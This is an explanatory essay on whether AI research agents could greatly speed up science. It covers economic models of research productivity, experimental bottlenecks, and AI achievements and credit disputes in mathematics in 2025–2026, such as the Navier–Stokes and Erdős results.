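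The evidence for fishing out comes mainly from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They treat growth as the number of effective researchers multiplied by research productivity, and find that effort is rising and productivity is falling across industries, products and firms. Keeping up the regular doubling of computer chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in the United States as a whole halves every 13 years, according to their summary quoted by Warsh in *The great productivity stagnation*.

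Suppose research effort jumps a thousandfold overnight and stays there. Progress at first becomes 178 times as fast, which is 1,000^0.75. But as technology improves, ideas get harder to find and the speed-up shrinks. If technology normally grows by 1.25% a year, the equation gives these results:

| Time since the jump | Speed of progress, compared with before | Total progress, in years at the old pace |
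|---|---|---|
| Start | 178 times | 0 |
| 1 year | 28 times | 62 |
| 5 years | 6 times | 111 |
| 10 years | 3 times | 133 |

A thousandfold rise in effort therefore makes progress about 13 times faster on average over the decade. Almost half of the progress comes in the first year. That is hard to believe, because the equation includes no time for running experiments or building anything.

The ten-year total doesn't depend much on *λ*, which is hard to measure. If *λ* changes, *β* has to change in proportion to fit the same history, and the two changes partly cancel out. The total is about 100 years with *λ* at 0.5 and about 150 with *λ* at 1. Copies of a single AI could still duplicate each other's work more than human researchers do, because they may all have the same ideas. Jimenez and colleagues already worry that methods become less diverse when many research groups use the same models.

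### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate how much research effort would produce a century of progress in ten years. To make progress ten times as fast immediately, effort would have to rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. To keep up that pace as ideas get harder to find, it would then have to grow by 40% a year, compared with about 4% historically. Over ten years, that growth multiplies effort by another 29. The combined increase is about 620-fold, and they later use a round figure of 1,000.

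The required increase in research effort depends on when it happens. Under the same equation, a 250-fold jump on the first day would be enough if it lasted all ten years, but effort that grew smoothly would have to reach about 2,700 times its starting level. The key assumption in each case is that the equation still holds far outside the range of past experience. Economists fitted it to a period in which research effort grew about 20-fold in 90 years.

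The calculation so far leaves out experiments and equipment. To allow for them, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the requirement another tenfold, to 10,000. They describe this assumption as conservative, and a model in one of their footnotes gives a similar figure. The model gives thinking a weight of 0.7 and physical inputs a weight of 0.3, because labour accounts for about 70% of research spending. If the physical inputs don't grow at all, the requirement rises twelvefold, from 620 to about 7,400.

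This step assumes that more thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments, though each further missing experiment takes more thinking to replace. In economists' terms, it assumes that the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments is 1. If the elasticity is well below 1, progress eventually reaches a limit that extra thinking cannot raise.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that overall progress is an average across fields. A century's worth of progress could come from mathematics, computer science and fields that rely heavily on simulation, even if medicine and particle physics made none. Their claim could therefore be true even if Amodei's, which is specifically about biology, is false. However, they note that a sector that becomes much more productive can shrink as a share of the economy, so its gains count for less in total productivity.

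They then estimate how much AI research effort would grow after parity, the point at which AI systems contribute as much to research as all human researchers. They think AI will probably reach parity within two decades, and everything that follows depends on this. In their conservative scenario, algorithms then become 2.5 times as efficient each year and the computing power available for running AI doubles, so research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in ten years. (Their text also gives ten billion for this scenario, but that doesn't match the growth rate.) In their aggressive scenario, where AI speeds up its own improvement, effort grows 25-fold a year, or a hundred trillion-fold in ten years.

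These projections assume that a gain in training efficiency lets a company run proportionally more copies, and that the share of computing power devoted to research doesn't fall. The first assumption is doubtful, because one argument in the footnotes implies that halving the computing power needed to run a model takes a fourfold gain in training efficiency. On that basis, the conservative scenario would produce a 100,000-fold increase instead of a ten-million-fold one, which is still ten times the requirement.

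Progress rises much more slowly than research effort in the equation. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a ten million-fold increase in effort, 1,000 times the required 10,000-fold increase, would produce more than 300 years of progress in a decade. Solving their equation with continuous growth gives about 280 years, or about 170 if physical inputs are held fixed, as in the footnote model.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a less optimistic equation. They credit Phil Trammell with the point that a growing population of AI researchers might do the easily divided tasks first, until progress depended on experiments that have to be run one after another. In their version of this model, each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount to the growth rate. Ten million times the effort would raise growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year. That is about 13 times as fast, little more than the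 tenfold speedup needed to fit a century of progress into a decade, and it doesn't allow for ideas getting harder to find. With that allowance, they concede, the case for a century in a decade is no longer clear. The conclusion therefore depends more on which equation is right than on exactly how fast AI effort grows.

### If more scientists haven't sped up science, why would AI?

The effective number of researchers in the world rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, but technology advanced at a roughly constant rate. It is therefore reasonable to doubt that a huge number of AI researchers would speed up progress.

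Part of the reply is that the increase was slow. In the idea production function, effort that grows by 4% a year is just enough to keep progress steady as ideas get harder to find. Progress speeds up only if effort grows faster than that, and a fivefold annual increase would be far faster. But economists chose the function's parameters to fit this same history, so the history can't also confirm the function. A function with an upper limit on the rate of discovery could fit the past just as well.

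Another reply, from Ekerdt and Wu's *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (2024), is that the average researcher has become less able. The share of the American labour force working in research has tripled since the 1960s. If the people with the most talent for research were already doing it, the profession could only grow by taking in people with less. Ekerdt and Wu estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by about 49% between 1960 and 2017, mainly because many more people went to college.

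Ekerdt and Wu can't observe ability directly, so they infer it from earnings. People who leave research for other graduate jobs tend to earn less than researchers who stay. They take this as a sign that those on the edge of the profession are less able than its average member. They combine this with changes since 1960 in how widely earnings vary and in how many people work in research. Earnings also depend on things other than talent, so the 49% figure is only as reliable as their model.

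A later summary of *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, with data up to 2021, concludes that the decline in research productivity is half as large after adjusting for researchers' ability. In the 2024 version, separating the fall in ability from the difficulty of finding ideas makes the predicted long-run growth rate 1.85 times as high.

This matters for AI because the millionth copy of a system is as able as the first. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the result as a reason to think *λ* would be closer to 1 for AI researchers. However, Ekerdt and Wu apply their correction to *β*, which represents fishing out. As a rough guide, dividing *β* by 1.85 raises the ten-year total in the thousandfold example from 133 years of progress to about 210.

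Patents give some independent support. In a 2026 appendix, Ekerdt and Wu compare inventors by the decade of their first patent, counting only patents from the first ten years of each career. Inventors who started in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. Ekerdt and Wu caution that part of this gap could reflect experience, because newer inventors may need longer to learn what they have to know. Neither lower ability nor longer training would hold back copies of a trained AI. But about half of the decline in research productivity remains after adjusting for ability, and to the extent that the remaining ideas are harder to find, they would be harder for an AI to find too.

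## How far can thinking speed up work that also needs experiments?

Most research alternates between thinking and physical work, and a system in the digital domain directly speeds up only the thinking. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science named after the engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect on a whole project. If thinking takes up a fraction *p* of the time and becomes *s* times as fast, and nothing else changes, then

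speed-up of the project = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a ten-year project involves three years of reading, planning and analysing, and seven years of building equipment, growing cells and waiting for results. If thinking becomes 100 times faster, the three years shrink to eleven days and the project takes about 7.03 years, so it is finished about 1.4 times as fast. Infinitely fast thinking would save only another eleven days. The real gain might be smaller, because researchers can do some of their thinking while an experiment runs.

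### Faster steps and fewer steps

Suppose the seven years of experiments consist of five rounds, each taking 1.4 years and depending on the result of the one before. An AI that chose its experiments well enough to need only two rounds would cut the seven years to 2.8. Because its faster thinking would add little time, the whole project would also take about 2.8 years, a 3.5-fold speedup.

Faster thinking alone speeds up the project 1.4 times. Cutting the rounds alone would speed it up 1.7 times if people still needed three years for the thinking. Doing both gives more than the product of these gains, which is about 2.5, because three years of thinking is a much bigger share of a short project than of a long one, so speeding it up helps more once the rounds are cut.

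Even so, better choices alone can't make this project ten times as fast. If the AI got everything right in a single round, that round would still take 1.4 years, so the project would be about seven times as fast. Speeding it up further would require shorter rounds, which means changing the experiments.

These figures all describe latency, the time one project takes. Throughput, the number of projects finished in a given time, can respond differently. A laboratory with one bench and several projects like this one can keep the bench constantly in use by running one project's experiments while the researchers on another are thinking. It then finishes a project every seven years, and faster thinking would not change that rate. Cutting each project from five rounds to two would let the laboratory finish one every 2.8 years, 2.5 times the old rate. Adding nine benches would multiply throughput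 by ten, but each project would still need five rounds.

Testing several candidates at once can also save time, but only if the group can choose them all before seeing any results. Amodei thinks researchers need a certain minimum number of rounds of experiments and hardware design to learn what they can't deduce.

### How much better could the choices be?

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated an agent that looks for improvements by testing one hypothesis at a time. Intelligence affects only which hypothesis it tests next. With probability *β*, the agent picks the best one available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction *r* of the hypotheses would lead to an improvement, its chance of picking a useful one is

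*β* + (1 − *β*) × *r*

An ordinary agent has *β* at 0.1, and a perfect one has *β* at 1. If one hypothesis in ten is useful, 19% of the ordinary agent's tests succeed and all of the perfect agent's do, so the perfect agent is about five times as fast. If one in a hundred is useful, it is about nine times as fast. However rare useful hypotheses become, it is never more than ten times as fast, which is the ratio of the two values of *β*.

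A large advantage over an ordinary agent doesn't guarantee quick results, either. When Luuk made three-quarters of the hypotheses useless, a highly intelligent agent's advantage rose from 1.8 to 7.5 times, but only because the ordinary agent became much slower; the intelligent one needed 13 steps instead of 12. In a search where each test took 100 times as long, even the perfect agent took about 95 times as long to finish.

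The ceiling of ten follows from the *β* that Luuk chose for the ordinary agent, which he did not base on measurements of human scientists. With a *β* of 0.01, the ceiling would be 100. So how much an AI could save by choosing better depends on how far human researchers are from the best possible choices. Luuk's agents also can't invent a quicker test or learn anything by reasoning alone.

François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed the original ARC puzzles, thinks people are already fairly close to optimal intelligence. In a post quoted in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, he describes intelligence as a conversion ratio that measures how efficiently a mind turns experience into models that work in new situations, and he says this ratio has an optimum. He compares raising it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, since a ball that is nearly round can't get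 much rounder. He treats speed, memory and recall as separate from intelligence, and thinks people can get most of these advantages from external tools.

If Chollet is right, an AI would gain mainly by reading more and thinking faster. Given the same information, it would need about as many rounds of experiments as a very good human team. Towell objects that a notebook doesn't help anyone consider hundreds of interacting variables at once, because people can hold only about seven items in mind. His example is AlphaFold. A protein's shape depends on interactions among many of its parts, and people failed for decades to predict it well, even with supercomputers.

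Towell also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no algorithm is best on every possible problem. This supports his case less, since Chollet's argument only requires people to do well on real-world problems. AlphaFold is better evidence because it concerns a real problem on which people with good tools were far from the optimum.

Towell concedes that people learn from few examples much better than AI does, and cites AI systems' lower scores on ARC. That evidence is now out of date, because GPT-6 Astra got a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's own software. But matching people can't show how much better than people AI could become at learning from few examples.

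### Can reasoning replace experiments?

Amdahl's law, applied to a fixed list of steps, doesn't let thinking replace any experiment. In practice, researchers can often make up for a shortage of experiments with better planning and analysis. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily they can do this. Economists usually build it into a constant-elasticity production function, which looks like this when reasoning and experiments have equal weight:

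output = (½ × *R*^*θ* + ½ × *E*^*θ*)^(1/*θ*)

Here *R* is the amount of reasoning and *E* the number of experiments, and both start at 1. The elasticity is 1/(1 − *θ*), so it is 0.5 when *θ* (theta) is −1. Output is then the harmonic mean of the two inputs, 2/(1/*R* + 1/*E*). If the number of experiments stays at 1, output can at most double, because 1/*R* only shrinks toward 0 as reasoning grows. If *θ* is 0, the elasticity is 1 and output is the square root of *R* × *E*. A thousandfold rise in reasoning then multiplies output by about 32, and more reasoning can raise output without limit.

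| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the reasoning | With 1,000 times | With unlimited reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |

Elasticities of 0.8 and 1 give similar results with ten times the reasoning, but the results differ almost fourfold with a thousand times. Experience with today's AI tools could therefore fit both values about equally well and still be of little use for predicting the effect of a superhuman system. The estimate by MacAskill and Moorhouse that holds experiments fixed uses an elasticity of 1, so it puts no ceiling on the speedup from more reasoning.

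### What AI would have to take over

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) uses a function of this kind to model a laboratory with a fixed budget. It divides research into many tasks, some done by people and some by machines, and *θ* describes how much a shortage in one task holds back the rest. Jones notes that Amdahl's law is the case *θ* = −1, because it combines the speeds of a system's parts as a weighted harmonic mean.

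If labour accounts for two-thirds of research spending and *θ* is −1, making machines infinitely productive at everything they already do would speed up progress only 2.25 times. Amdahl's law on its own would give 1.5 times. The other factor of 1.5 arises because the laboratory can move the money it saves to tasks that people still do. If AI could perform only half of the non-labour tasks, and centrifuges, telescopes and buildings did the rest, the speedup would fall to 1.44 times.

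A much larger speedup would require AI to take over work that people do now. An infinitely productive AI could make progress up to four times as fast if it took over a quarter of the human tasks, and up to 225 times as fast if it took over 90% of them. Even such an AI would need to take over roughly half of them for a tenfold gain. Jones concludes that Amodei's "country of geniuses" would not deliver a tenfold gain in a field where computers can't do most of the human research tasks.

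His model measures progress per dollar and doesn't include waiting times. In the model, a laboratory can always buy more of whatever is scarce, but in practice money can't make a cell culture grow ten times faster. The 225-fold figure is therefore closer to a gain in throughput, and the time needed to get any one result could fall by far less.

Jones adds that bottlenecks also exist between fields. Economic growth depends more on the areas where progress is slow than on those where it is fast, so a tenfold gain in a few sciences would not make the economy grow ten times as fast. Still, much smaller gains would add up. Over 150 years, growth of 1.8% a year multiplies living standards by about 15, and growth of 2.6% by almost 50.

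### What evidence could fix the elasticity?

The most direct evidence comes from changing one input and measuring the effect on output. Ahmadpoor and Jones did something like this in 2019 for research teams in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. According to Jones, they found that *θ* was negative in every field and about −1 in the median one, which is an elasticity of about 0.5. But they compared teams with different people, not laboratories with different amounts of equipment, and a shortage of talent may not have the same effect as a shortage of bench time.

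Jones says a matrix calculation that his computer does in a minute would take him a lifetime by hand, yet progress in understanding economics has not sped up nearly as much. Telescopes, microscopes and spectrometers improved enormously on the human senses, but the rate of scientific progress did not rise to match. These cases are good evidence that greatly improving one task doesn't help much on its own, but weaker evidence about an AI that improves most of the thinking tasks at once.

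A better test would give similar laboratories different amounts of AI reasoning and bench time, then count the results that other groups could replicate. Jones proposes a version of this with AI benchmarks, where researchers would vary the inputs to each task and measure the final outcome. The test would have to include very large increases in reasoning to distinguish 0.8 from 1, and last long enough for laboratories to change how they work. Economists have begun to make such estimates for AI research, where the experiments run on computers, but those estimates may not hold for a field that works with mice.

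### What would stay scarce?

The production function groups everything except reasoning under "experiments", but research faces several different limits, and thinking can do more about some than others. Amodei lists five: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, intrinsic complexity, constraints from humans, and physical laws.

He thinks the main problem with biological data is quality. Researchers need measurements that isolate one effect from thousands of others, and better instruments could provide them. Intrinsic complexity is harder to overcome. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. If the error doubled every day, measurements a thousand times as precise would extend a forecast by only about ten days.

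Constraints from humans include laws, habits and the duty not to harm anyone. Amodei mentions nuclear power and supersonic flight as technologies that worked but had much less impact because of regulation or misplaced fears. Physical laws set the firmest limits, such as the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information.

In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, assumes an AI that is better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly all scientific work in the digital domain. DeBardeleben predicts a "scarcity inversion", in which reasoning becomes plentiful and four other resources become scarce: selection (deciding which questions and proposals deserve attention), physical access (getting experiments and observations done), validation (finding out which claims the evidence supports) and institutional choice (having somebody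 accountable decide whether to act on a result, fund more work or accept a risk).

His example is a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions, and simulations reduce these to forty. The programme chooses six to make, but the instrument schedule only has room to measure two. Researchers then have to relate the measurements to calibration records and to how each sample was processed before they can declare a success. If the agents had proposed 100,000 compositions, the laboratory would still have measured only two, though perhaps two better ones.

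One objection is that selection and validation are mostly reasoning, so AI should make them less scarce too. DeBardeleben answers that the limit remains wherever a task needs something that inference can't supply, such as a measurement nobody has made or authority that only an institution can give. DeBardeleben thereby concedes much of the objection, because although physical access and institutional choice remain limits, selection and validation stay scarce only where they depend on those two or where AI is bad at them.

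AI does currently seem to be bad at selection. DeBardeleben cites a system that Pal and colleagues ran for up to 2,000 iterations. It kept producing new concepts, but after a few hundred iterations they stopped getting further from its starting point. He also cites work in which automatic methods for ranking hypotheses were far from reliable. Even a good ranking can fail if all the top proposals share one mistaken assumption, so he suggests that facilities reserve some capacity for experiments that could disprove that assumption.

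An institution's own rules partly determine how much it slows research. DeBardeleben would let agents run low-risk experiments without asking permission, as long as a separate review decides what counts as evidence. A laboratory that set limits in advance on what agents may run could avoid waiting for approval of each experiment.

### Does the outside world set a speed limit on AI itself?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the related argument in *AI as Normal Technology* that the outside world limits how fast developers can make AI useful. Cotra and Narayanan debate this claim in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* To become good at booking travel or driving a car, an AI has to learn from failures in real conditions. Developers have to wait for that data, and people may not want to be test subjects in the meantime. Narayanan thinks that much of the learning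 has to happen inside real organisations, and that progress is slower where mistakes have serious consequences.

Cotra answers that skills may transfer from settings where practice is easy to get. For example, an AI that has done ten million practice runs on video games might need only 10,000 real examples, instead of ten million, to become a lawyer. She also suspects that current systems are unreliable mainly because they lack a few general abilities, such as noticing their own errors and learning from little data. An AI with these abilities might not need long practice in every job.

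Her other answer is that AI companies could change first, by using AI to speed up their own research, while cautious professions might take decades to adopt it. Narayanan expects the effects on the rest of the world to be gradual whatever happens inside the companies.

Narayanan accepts that strong transfer would count against his view. He would be most convinced if developers built a real-world skill, such as driving or planning weddings, almost entirely in a laboratory. They had this conversation in April 2025. AI still does better on checkable problems than on freelance projects, which suggests that transfer has been partial at best.

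In science, Cotra's reply works better for skills than for facts. Practice in simulation could teach an AI to plan an experiment or recognise a faulty instrument, but not whether an untested compound damages the liver, unless the simulation already predicted that correctly.

### Getting around the bottleneck

A good enough reasoner might be able to change which experiments are needed. It could learn more from existing data and redesign the work to depend less on slow experiments. The arguments for tight limits on the speedup mostly assume that the required experiments are fixed.

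CRISPR and AlphaFold are reasons to take the first possibility seriously, because in both cases biologists had published a great deal of useful information before anyone made full use of it. Luuk discusses Nick Bostrom's view that a superintelligence could infer a lot from very little evidence. But analysing data can't add information about the thing measured, a limit that information theorists call the data-processing inequality. If two theories predict the same result for every experiment so far, no analysis of those results can decide between them, though an AI could still work out which new experiment would.

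Luuk replies to Bostrom that discoveries made by reasoning become knowledge only after a test. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and did not detect it until 2012. This example gives Luuk's point only limited support, since physicists built on the theory for decades in the meantime. A well-supported guess is often enough to plan the next experiment, even when it is not enough to justify giving someone a drug. An AI that made better guesses could start later stages of research early and abandon those based on guesses that proved wrong.

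Redesigning the work can speed it up more, because it can shorten the rounds themselves. In the ten-year example, a tenfold gain with two rounds would require each round to take under six months instead of almost seventeen months. Amodei expects severe bottlenecks to limit AI at first, but he expects AI to increasingly work around them. It might develop cell tests that replace experiments on live animals, build better instruments, or improve the system of clinical trials.

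Researchers have to test a new method too. Before they can trust a cell test in place of an animal test, they have to know that its results predict what happens in animals. If old records contain enough animal results, the comparison might take a few weeks. Otherwise, researchers have to run the slow animal experiment again. Once the new test works, though, every later project can use it. The elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments is therefore probably lower in the first few years than over a few decades, so a single estimate could be too high for the early years or too low for the longer period.

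Some fields also offer more room for redesign than others. DeBardeleben expects closed-loop laboratories, in which AI agents choose experiments and control the instruments, to help most where researchers can standardise samples and procedures, and to help less with fieldwork, unique observations and very large facilities.

Ageing is one of the hardest cases because it takes decades. Amodei thinks the most important requirement may be a reliable biological marker of ageing that would quickly show researchers whether a treatment works. An AI could look for one in stored blood samples from people whose lifespans are already known. That would save decades of waiting, but it would not prove that a drug that improves the marker also makes people live longer.

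## What has AI achieved in mathematics and algorithm design, where no experiment is needed?

Pure mathematics needs no experiments, so if better thinking can speed up any science, it should speed up mathematics first. That seems to have happened in 2026. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, was released exactly six months after a language model first resolved a somewhat famous open problem. But mathematicians have confirmed some of the year's results much more firmly than others, and some of the proofs are so long that nobody fully understands them.

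### How the loop works

In a fully digital loop, the result of each check can feed directly into the next proposal. The degree–diameter problem is a simple example. It asks how many points a network can have if each point has at most a fixed number of links (the degree) and can reach every other point within a fixed number of steps (the diameter). With three links and two steps, the answer is ten. A point has at most three neighbours, and each neighbour leads to at most two more points, so the network can have at most 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 points, and a network of that size exists.

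For most larger values nobody knows the answer, so researchers look for bigger networks and keep a table of records. A computer can check any proposal by counting links and steps. If the proposal fails, the number of pairs that are too far apart measures how close it came.

In FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, a language model received some of the best programs so far and wrote a new one, which an automatic evaluator then ran and scored. One of its targets was the cap set problem, which is to find the largest number of points one can choose from a grid with three positions in each dimension so that no three lie on a line. DeBardeleben recounts that FunSearch made the largest improvement in 20 years to the lower bound on how fast that number grows as dimensions are added.

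AlphaEvolve, a later DeepMind system, found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (tables) of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The school method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's method, unbeaten in this setting for 56 years, takes 49. The saving matters more for large matrices, because a program can treat a large matrix as a 4×4 table of blocks, each block as a 4×4 table of smaller blocks, and so on. A matrix with 1,024 rows has five such levels, so the number of multiplications falls by about 10%, to (48/49)^5 of what Strassen's method needs. The practical gain may be smaller, because computers also spend time on additions and on moving data.

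A proof either passes or fails, so it gives a search less guidance than a network does. AI systems get around this by splitting a theorem into many smaller ones and checking each in Lean. In August 2026 Anthropic used its model Claude to write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. Anthropic reports that Claude ran for eleven days and that people wrote no mathematics or Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal. Claude's agents proved 30,300 intermediate theorems and used 29,500 of them, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

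Claude's proof shows that turning a very long proof into checkable code can now take days instead of years, at least when there is earlier work to build on. It drew on several projects, including one that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led since 2024 to formalise the same theorem. The proof did not add a new theorem, and Buzzard said we learn nothing about mathematics from it.

### The Erdős problems

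The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of open problems, which became an early test of whether AI could do original mathematics. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them, but it had found the solutions in already published papers. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website listing the problems, pointed out that "open" on his site only meant he didn't know of a solution.

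Finding a forgotten paper is useful because it saves people from proving its results again. But the episode shows that a claim of discovery can easily be wrong even when the mathematics is right. A Lean check would not have caught the mistake, because a correct proof of an old theorem would also pass.

Real solutions soon followed. By January 2026, people working with AI had proved and formalised some previously open Erdős problems, according to a timeline published by Lean. In May, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which says that the number of pairs exactly one unit apart among *n* points in a plane can grow only slightly faster than *n*. Understanding AI's six months start with this somewhat famous problem.

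### What did OpenAI prove about Navier–Stokes?

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density that can't be compressed, the main equation is

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*Δ*u* + *f*

Here *u* is the velocity at each point, *p* the pressure, *ν* (nu) the viscosity and *f* any outside force. The second term on the left describes how the fluid carries its own motion along, which can concentrate that motion in a small region. The viscosity term smooths the motion out. For about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether viscosity always keeps the flow smooth, or whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time.

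In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, with $1 million for each solution. The institute accepts a proof of any one of four statements. Under statements A and B, smooth flows stay smooth when no outside force acts, in infinite space (A) or in a repeating box (B). Under C and D, a flow can break down in those same two settings, and a smooth outside force is allowed.

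In September 2026 OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of statements C and D in the official problem description. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) restates the theorem: for any positive viscosity, there is a smooth force, confined to a limited region, that takes a fluid from rest to unbounded speed while its energy stays finite. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inward and becomes long and thin. Energy depends on the square of the speed, so each time the speed doubles, the fast-moving region has to shrink to a quarter of its volume or less.

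The difficulty was to keep the force smooth, so that the breakdown comes from the fluid's own motion. An infinitely strong force would easily produce infinite speed. Several terms in the equation become enormous near the singularity and have to cancel almost exactly.

The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* questions whether a result with an outside force meets the prize criteria, and takes OpenAI's decision not to claim the money as a sign of doubt. That inference is weak, because statements C and D of the prize problem explicitly allow a force. But the theorem leaves statements A and B open, so it doesn't settle whether a fluid can break down without an outside force.

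### Eighty-eight hours of search

On 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, OpenAI set groups of AI agents to work on all the open ones, using an unreleased model. The group that solved Navier–Stokes had around 10,000 agents running at once and reached a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and verify the argument in Lean.

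If all 10,000 agents had worked the whole time, they would have put in 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time human work. The real figure is probably lower, because OpenAI moved agents onto the problem partway through. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens (pieces of words), or 13 million each. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* that OpenAI put the cost in the millions of dollars. This is affordable for one famous problem but not for most questions mathematicians work on.

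People made several important decisions. They chose the problems and assigned the four statements to separate groups. They also set easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which omit viscosity. After nearly 100 agents solved a version of the Euler problem in about 50 hours, the researchers moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

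The agents apparently did the mathematics, but people noticed which problem had become promising and moved the resources there. Current systems do poorly at this kind of research taste. Outsiders can't easily judge how much their choice mattered because OpenAI's papers describe no method, as *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) notes.

### The dispute over credit

The rumours turned out to be about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* explains that they had solved the forced Euler problem, in which an outside force pushes on a fluid without viscosity. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that rumours of their method had reached OpenAI, and that researchers there then used a language model to complete the work with a single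 prompt.

OpenAI denies seeing any of the pair's work before they published it, and says that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. OpenAI acknowledges that the pair were first on the forced Euler problem, and points out that its own Euler proof uses no force.

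Lean can't settle who had the idea, because it only checks whether the proof is valid. If the central idea came from Buckmaster and Alpöge, the 88 hours are less impressive, because they measure how fast AI can finish a discovery that people had begun. Even by OpenAI's account, the rumour gave the company a reason to think that such a problem was within reach. The dispute could also slow science slightly if it discourages researchers from using the labs' tools on unpublished work. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) treats that possibility as the main question the dispute raises.

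### Have mathematicians accepted the proof?

The Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). But *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), published in October by a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, found that the Lean code is not a faithful translation of the written proof. In one lemma, the written proof claims a stronger estimate than the code proves, so the check doesn't guarantee that the written proof is right.

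Hansen still thinks the code reflects a real solution. OpenAI said its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

Other mathematicians have tried to make the argument readable. In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, Lei and Ren (2026) rewrite the construction of the main flow. They call OpenAI's work a major advance on the prize problem and claim no original contribution. The companion paper, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026), which covers the small, rapid pulses that cancel the remaining error, did not appear until November. People needed about two months to produce a version that others could follow of a proof the agents had found in less than four days.

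Official recognition will take longer still. The Clay Institute requires publication in an eligible outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). It therefore could not award a prize for any of the autumn's results before late 2028. The rules may change. Commenting on the Riemann proof in December, the institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the rules were "drawn up in a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

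By then Buckmaster and Alpöge had claimed a stronger result. Their paper, posted on 20 November, argues that a fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force, which would show that smooth flows do not always stay smooth on their own. Nobody outside the team had checked it, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. The proof depends on a numerical certificate that the pair had not yet released, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026).

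### Seven hundred manuscripts and three larger claims

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, after giving it about 4,000 open problems. (Understanding AI gives 706 results, and Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* gives 719 manuscripts.) DeBardeleben reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of results. If each family answered one of the problems, the model solved about 9% of them. DeBardeleben also reports that an average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service.

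DeBardeleben says that many of the proofs have Lean formalisations, though he doesn't say what share, and that the others may contain errors. The 722 manuscripts are therefore claims, and the number of new theorems could be noticeably lower. He uses the release as an example of his scarcity inversion, because producing the results took much less work than reviewing, correcting and absorbing them will.

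On 26 October OpenAI announced three larger results, including a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. A set that contains a line segment of length one in every direction can have zero volume, but according to the conjecture it must still have the full dimension of the space around it. Mathematicians had proved this only for up to three dimensions.

Another is a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, which computer scientists had long assumed was true. It concerns the puzzle of setting *n* switches on or off to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three switches. Trying every combination takes about 2^*n* steps. Better algorithms take fewer, but under the hypothesis, every algorithm needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* above zero.

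A disproof does not necessarily make any real problem easier to solve. An algorithm that took 2^(*n*/log₂ *n*) steps would refute the hypothesis, but with a thousand switches it would still need about 10^30 steps. OpenAI released the model's output for this result and for Kakeya, and at the end of October experts were only beginning to work out what the two results meant.

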